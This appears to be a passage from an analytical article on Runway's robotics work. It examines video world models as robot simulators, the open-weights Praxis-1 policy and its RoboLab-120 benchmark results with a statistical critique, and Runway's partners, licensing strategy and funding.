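To reduce the bias, Tu and colleagues altered the commands from successful runs, for example by making the gripper open too early, and rewarded HF-WM for following the altered commands in a physically plausible way. Before this training, a cup in the generated video stayed in the air after the gripper released it, but afterwards it fell. In a test on six policies, HF-WM's predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points. Runway has not shown this kind of absolute accuracy. However, the test was easier in one respect, because HF-WM received each policy's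 finished series of actions. The policies never had to react to generated frames, so errors had less chance to build up.

### Does predicting pixels lead to a simulator?

The February study also bears on the founders' argument that a video model becomes a world model with enough scale. Chen and colleagues wrote that the best world model for robotics requires large-scale and diverse data, and that their results support this approach. The support is weak because they did not test a version of GWM Robotics trained without the general video, so it is unclear how much of the 0.95 came from that video and how much from the robot data added later.

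Ma and colleagues did run such a comparison on a smaller model. Training only on their own robot recordings gave an average quality score of 0.565. Adding recordings from other robots raised it to 0.594, and adding general videos of physical events raised it to 0.614. These results favour Runway's approach. But size alone did not help much. A video model with 22 billion parameters scored lower than one with 5 billion, and the best existing model had only 2 billion but had trained on robotics and driving.

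In the same study, people compared generated runs with real ones and scored whether the outcomes matched. Measures of visual fidelity predicted those scores best, with a correlation of 0.78. But a steady background correlated negatively with the scores (−0.45), because a frozen video has a perfectly steady background and does not respond to commands. Ma and colleagues conclude that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run matters more than looking realistic for a short one.

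Both parts of that conclusion matter for GWM Robotics. How well a model followed actions depended heavily on the method of feeding in commands. With no commands, a test model scored 0.158 for matching the arm's real path. One common method raised this only to 0.162, so the commands had little effect. Marking the intended movements on a map aligned with the image raised it to 0.353. Runway's study doesn't describe how its model receives commands. On long runs, one open video model's similarity to the real recording fell from about 14 decibels in the first eight seconds to under 9 in the next eight. Runway says its model can run for 30 seconds in real time, compared with 8 seconds for Google's Veo Robotics, but it gives no figures for how accuracy changes over that time.

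Two other approaches also work. Li and colleagues built a model that gives commands the same importance as images, rather than starting from a video generator, and reached a correlation of 0.918 on real tasks. PolaRiS uses a physics simulator to handle contact between objects. When Jain and colleagues tried the video model Ctrl-World on PolaRiS scenes instead, it often hallucinated when the robot touched something, and its MMRV was 0.23. But they concede that cloth, other soft materials and complex contact remain hard for conventional simulators. A model trained on video should have an advantage in those cases, but Runway did not report results for them separately.

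HF-WM may be the best guide to what a model that predicts pixels needs to become a useful simulator. Tu and colleagues started with Cosmos 3, an Nvidia model that already handled video and actions, and then trained it on failures. So predicting pixels can produce a useful simulator, but the evidence doesn't support Runway's stronger view that most of the improvement will come from scale.

### What about cars?

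Runway has shown much less for cars. Germanidis used the example of the turn to explain what a model could do, not to report a test. Journalists reported in 2025 that Runway was talking with car companies, but none of the three GWM-1 variants was for driving, and the February study involved no vehicles. Szkutak reported that Runway planned to fine-tune its existing models for self-driving customers.

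Its rivals there are specialists such as Wayve, a British company that sells self-driving software to carmakers including Nissan. Wayve has relied on synthetic data and world models from the beginning, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Its driving model GAIA-3 can change the car's path in a recorded scene while keeping the rest of the scene consistent, which is very close to what Germanidis described. Developers also have an alternative to video models. Jain and colleagues note that earlier researchers tested driving policies in realistic reconstructions of real places.

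A good result with a robot arm would not carry over to a road, because other drivers react when a car turns left, while a bowl on a table stays where it is. Safety also depends more on rare failures than on average progress. Suppose a car's software would cause 20 collisions in 1,000 dangerous situations, and the simulator turns half of them into near misses. The simulator would show only 10 collisions, though it might still rank that software correctly against a worse version. A developer could reasonably use the collisions it shows to choose situations to try on a test track, but a run without collisions would be very weak evidence that the software is safe.

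## Who uses Runway's robotics products, and has the business case held up?

When Runway published its robot test in February 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that Nvidia and Berkshire Grey, a maker of warehouse robots, were helping to develop its simulator, GWM Robotics, and adding it to their own training and testing of policies. Runway named three more companies in September, when it announced Praxis-1, a model that controls robots directly.

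| Company | Named | Runway product | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | February 2026 | GWM Robotics | Integrates it into policy training and evaluation |
| Berkshire Grey | February 2026 | GWM Robotics | Integrates it into policy training and evaluation |
| Noble Machines | September 2026 | Praxis-1 | Runs it on a legged humanoid robot |
| Standard Bots | September 2026 | Praxis-1 | Runs it on a six-axis industrial arm |
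| Ultra | September 2026 | Praxis-1 | Runs it on a two-armed warehouse robot |

Runway calls these companies partners and does not say whether any of them pays. Robot makers often try a new model before deciding whether to buy, so the list shows interest rather than sales.

Nvidia is the weakest evidence of demand because it has other ties to Runway. It invested in the company, supplied some of the training data for GWM Robotics, and sells the chips that the models run on. The other four are stronger evidence because they make robots and have to decide whether a model is good enough to put in them.

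Runway's announcements of the February test and of Praxis-1 do not name a self-driving company. *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) mentions autonomous driving only as an example of a field that is short of data. The omission is noticeable because talks with car companies were a major part of the story in 2025, though a carmaker might well keep such work private.

### From a menu of services to one free model

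In spring 2026 Runway offered robot developers four things, all based on GWM-1:

- a policy model that Runway would fine-tune for the customer's robot and tasks
- a licence to use GWM-1 as the starting point for the customer's own policy
- simulated tests of existing policies
- new versions of existing recordings, with different lighting, objects or surroundings

Customers did not need special computing equipment to start. For the simulated tests, they submitted camera images and a series of actions. These tests seem to have replayed commands chosen in advance, which would be easier than the closed-loop test in the February study.

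By late November, Runway's robotics page led with Praxis-1, which developers could download and run themselves. The page no longer listed simulated tests or altered recordings, although Runway may still provide them on request. Runway's spring offer had already included a policy model, which controls a robot directly. But Runway now gave less prominence to simulation, its main pitch to robot makers in 2025.

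### What Praxis-1 does

Praxis-1 is a world action model, a policy built on a video model. According to Nvidia, a vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model that learned to describe pictures before any training on robot data, while a world action model starts from one that learned to predict how a scene will change.

Suppose a robot has to lift a plank from a pile. Praxis-1 receives the camera images so far, $o_{\le t}$, the state of the robot's joints, $q_t$, and the instruction, $l$. It then predicts the next $k$ images and the commands $a$ together:

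$$p(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+k},\; a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_{\le t}, q_t, l)$$

The predicted video might show the plank rising and the one beneath it sliding to the left, and the commands have to match that motion. The approach should help when a robot has to anticipate movement. Its obvious weakness, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, is that the robot may touch something unexpectedly and make the predicted video wrong.

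Runway announced Praxis-1 on 30 September and released it on 11 November. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model has 27 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design, so only part of the network processes each input. The weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model are free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Developers can retrain the whole model or use LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The model runs on Nvidia hardware, from data-centre chips to the Jetson Thor, a computer that fits inside a robot.

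### How good is it?

Runway's main result comes from RoboLab-120, an Nvidia benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a small red cup in a bin. Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2 per cent of 1,200 episodes, compared with 42.9 per cent for FLUX 3 Action, 36.8 per cent for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano and 28.0 per cent for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

Runway printed these four scores under the title "RoboLab-120 Leaderboard", with Praxis-1 at the top. On Nvidia's full leaderboard, Praxis-1 was fifth in early December, and the leader, AMP1, scored 86.0 per cent. Runway's narrower written claim, that Praxis-1 is the best world action model on the list, is correct. Runway also says that it beats every VLA with open weights. But a robot maker choosing a policy would want to know about the four systems that scored higher. One of them, Lakeside, scored 51.0 per cent with 5 billion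 parameters, less than a fifth as many as Praxis-1.

The lead over FLUX 3 Action is small enough to be luck. Praxis-1 succeeded 555 times and FLUX 3 Action 515 times. If all the episodes were independent, the gap in standard errors would be

$$z = \frac{0.4625 - 0.4292}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.4625 \times 0.5375}{1200} + \dfrac{0.4292 \times 0.5708}{1200}}} \approx 1.6$$

Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The episodes were not really independent, since each model tried each task ten times. The evidence for a difference between the models is therefore somewhat stronger than this figure suggests for these 120 tasks, but it could be weaker for tabletop work in general.

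The breakdown by difficulty is more favourable to Runway:

| Tasks | Episodes per model | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 640 | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Moderate | 390 | 47.9% | 39.2% |
| Complex | 170 | 40.0% | 28.2% |

Praxis-1 was slightly behind on simple tasks and well ahead on the others. On moderate and complex tasks combined, it led by 9.6 percentage points, or about 3.3 standard errors by the same calculation. Favorable subgroups are easy to find after seeing the results, so this lead needs confirmation. Still, one would hope that a model that predicts what happens next would have an advantage on longer tasks.

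Runway also tested Praxis-1 in simulation on a robot that was not in its training data, the one Google used with its RT-1 policy. After Runway fine-tuned it for this robot, Praxis-1 succeeded in 80.0 per cent of attempts on the SimplerEnv benchmark, compared with 52.4 per cent for the original RT-1 policy. This shows that the model can adapt to a new robot, but RT-1 dates from 2022 and is easy to beat.

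Nvidia reports that policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab, which tests them in simulation, as on RoboArena, the real-robot benchmark that Runway used in February. Praxis-1 is therefore likely to be better than π0.5 on real robots too, but its score is too close to FLUX 3 Action's to say much about which of those two is better.

The only success rates from a real workplace come from Noble Machines. They appear in Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an automated French summary of an article in The Robot Report. After half an hour of examples, the robot picked up wooden planks one at a time and put them in a container in all 15 attempts. It then emptied a messy pile of planks, which it had not seen before, in 6 out of 10 attempts.

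Learning a useful task from half an hour of examples is impressive, but the results come from very few trials. Nvidia's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* uses an exact method for calculating 95 per cent intervals, which gives a true success rate between 78 and 100 per cent for the first task and between 26 and 88 per cent for the second. Clearing a pile also takes many successful grasps. If each pile held ten planks and the grasps were independent, clearing 60 per cent of piles would require about 95 per cent success per plank. That would be good for a first trial, but a warehouse would still need somebody nearby to handle the four in ten piles left uncleared.

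Runway admits that Praxis-1 has trouble with objects that look alike, ambiguous instructions and long series of actions, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway publie Praxis-1, un modèle d'action du monde à poids ouverts* (2026). The trouble with similar objects is awkward because in September Runway used a video of many near-identical objects to show Praxis-1 handling a case where other policies fail. Runway gave no success rate with the video. On RoboLab, Praxis-1 did worst on tasks that depend on recognising an object's colour, size or type, scoring 38.3 per cent.

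### Can web video replace robot recordings?

The business case for Praxis-1 depends largely on one experiment. Robot developers usually collect training data by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task. Runway trained models on either ordinary web video or video of teleoperated robots, fine-tuned them, and measured how far from the target they placed an object. After 1,000 hours of video, the average error over 93 evaluation pairs was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video.

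If web video works as well as robot video, Runway has an advantage over robotics companies because it already knows how to train on huge amounts of video. Both models still needed robot data for fine-tuning, though. Web video may replace robot video in the first stage of training, but developers will still have to record some demonstrations.

In *Runway Praxis-1*, an analysis posted on a Korean developers' forum, Park (2026) points out how little Runway's announcement discloses. The chart shows only three amounts of video, and Runway did not identify the robot, the task or the amount of robot data used in fine-tuning. Park estimates from the chart that the error at 10 hours was roughly 18.2 cm for web video and 18.6 cm for robot video. On these estimates, a hundred times more web video reduced the error by about 2.1 cm, while the standard error on each point was about 1.1 cm.

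These numbers are too imprecise to strongly support Runway's two conclusions. If the measurements were independent, the standard error of a difference between two such points would be about 1.6 cm. The experiment could then miss a difference of 2 or 3 cm between the two kinds of video, and the improvement from more web video is only about 1.3 standard errors. Even if that improvement is real, it is only about 1 cm for every tenfold increase in video. In a task like putting a cube in a bowl, an error of 16 cm would usually leave the cube on the table. More video may well help, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that video alone will make a robot precise.

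### Why give the model away?

Runway's public argument is partly patriotic. The company says that American leadership in robotics and other physical uses of AI requires more open and compatible American models than exist today, and that open weights let hardware makers run, inspect and adapt a model on their own terms. Nvidia takes a similar position. In July 2026, it joined more than 200 companies and organisations in signing the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

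Runway's argument is stronger on the benefits to robot makers than on national leadership. A company that builds an unusual arm can adapt Praxis-1 without sending its recordings to a supplier or worrying that the supplier will withdraw the model. But the Apache licence gives the same rights to robot makers in every country, so Runway would have to argue that America gains when others build on its models, even if some of them are competitors.

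Runway also has a commercial reason to release a free model. It is new to robotics, and a free model is a good way to get developers to try its technology. Some of them may later pay for help, and Runway invites anyone planning a deployment to contact its robotics team. But *Model licensing*, Runway's sales material for annual licences to its closed models, says that open weights give customers "a weaker model and a to-do list". It suggests robotics as one use for these licences, with customers building their own policies on Runway's world action model.

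Runway does not explain how that licensed model differs from Praxis-1, the world action model it gives away. It may be keeping a better version for paying customers. If not, the licence mainly adds intermediate versions of the model, delivery into the customer's software and help from Runway's researchers, since the free release already includes the weights and fine-tuning code. Selling expert help can be a decent business, but unlike selling access to a model, it needs more staff as it grows. The free weights also compete with GWM-1. A developer who might have licensed GWM-1 in April to build a policy could download a policy for free in November.

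The same licensing page includes a proposal for game companies to use a Runway model to turn crude computer graphics into realistic pictures. A conventional game engine would still handle the rules and the score.

Nvidia has a simpler reason to support open models, because it can sell chips to developers whichever model they choose. In June 2026 it founded the Cosmos Coalition, a group of companies that develop open world models, with Runway as a founding member. In *Introducing the Cosmos Coalition* (2026), Runway promised that the first project would be a base model developed with Nvidia. Runway later wrote that Praxis-1 builds on its work in the coalition, but did not say that Praxis-1 was the joint model.

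The coalition gives Runway attention and a powerful ally in Nvidia, but the alliance isn't exclusive. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) also lists Black Forest Labs as an initial partner. Black Forest Labs develops the FLUX models and is Runway's closest rival in world action models.

### What the money shows

Valenzuela announced $315 million of new funding on 10 February 2026, from investors including Nvidia, Adobe and the chip maker AMD. SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026) cited a TechCrunch source who put the company's value at $5.3 billion, up from just over $3 billion ten months earlier. Runway's early pitches to investors did not include robotics, but Germanidis told Szkutak in 2025 that its backers supported the expansion.

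Revenue looks less impressive. The February round valued Runway at $5.3 billion, which Sacra estimates is about 53 times its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing subscriptions and contracts. That implies revenue of about $100 million a year. Runway had reportedly hoped to reach an annualised $300 million by the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because Sacra's figure is an outside estimate and annualised revenue can include one-off sales, but differences in definition don't easily explain such a wide gap.

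Growth then picked up, according to Sacra, and a May 2026 report said Runway had recently added $40 million in recurring revenue. If all of that came on top of Sacra's estimate, the total would be about $140 million, still less than half of the 2025 target.

None of these figures separates robotics or games from film, advertising and other creative work, so the new $40 million could have come from any of them. The customers SiliconANGLE named in February were Shutterstock, which sells stock images, and Robinhood, a share-trading app. Runway gave no sales figures for robotics when it released Praxis-1, and Le Fil Robotique found no announced prices, deployment numbers or industrial installations.

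Runway's funding doesn't prove that the business case has held up either. Three of its investors, Nvidia, AMD and the investment firm Fidelity, also backed World Labs (2026), which lists robotics among its aims and announced a funding round eight days after Runway did. Investors who back several rivals are betting that world models will matter, but they don't necessarily expect Runway to win.

### Has robotics begun to outgrow film?

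Runway has to sell to robot makers who can already get similar tools for free. The most direct competitor is Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which developers can use both to simulate the results of a robot's actions and to build policies, as Runway's products have allowed them to do. Praxis-1 scored 9.5 percentage points higher than Cosmos 3 Nano on RoboLab. But Nvidia also has a smaller policy, Cosmos 3 Edge, that needs only about 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, against roughly 70 for Praxis-1 in the benchmark. Edge succeeded only half as often, at 22.9 per cent, but some robot makers may accept a weaker model that costs less to run and that they can then train for one task.

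World Labs competes more on simulation. Its first product, Marble, creates lasting 3D worlds from text, images or video, which suits developers who want a robot to return to the same room many times. Luma now has its robotics lab, but Runway is ahead in at least one respect because it has released a robot policy that outsiders can download and test.

Germanidis's 2025 forecast that robotics and games would outgrow film had no date, so it is too early to call it wrong. Runway has made fast technical progress. Within about 16 months it had a simulator, a competitive robot policy and three robot makers running that policy on their own machines. But it has not named a paying robotics customer or published any robotics revenue, and its best-known robotics product is free. For now, the forecast depends on robot makers paying for something beyond Praxis-1, such as a stronger closed model or help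 with deployment.
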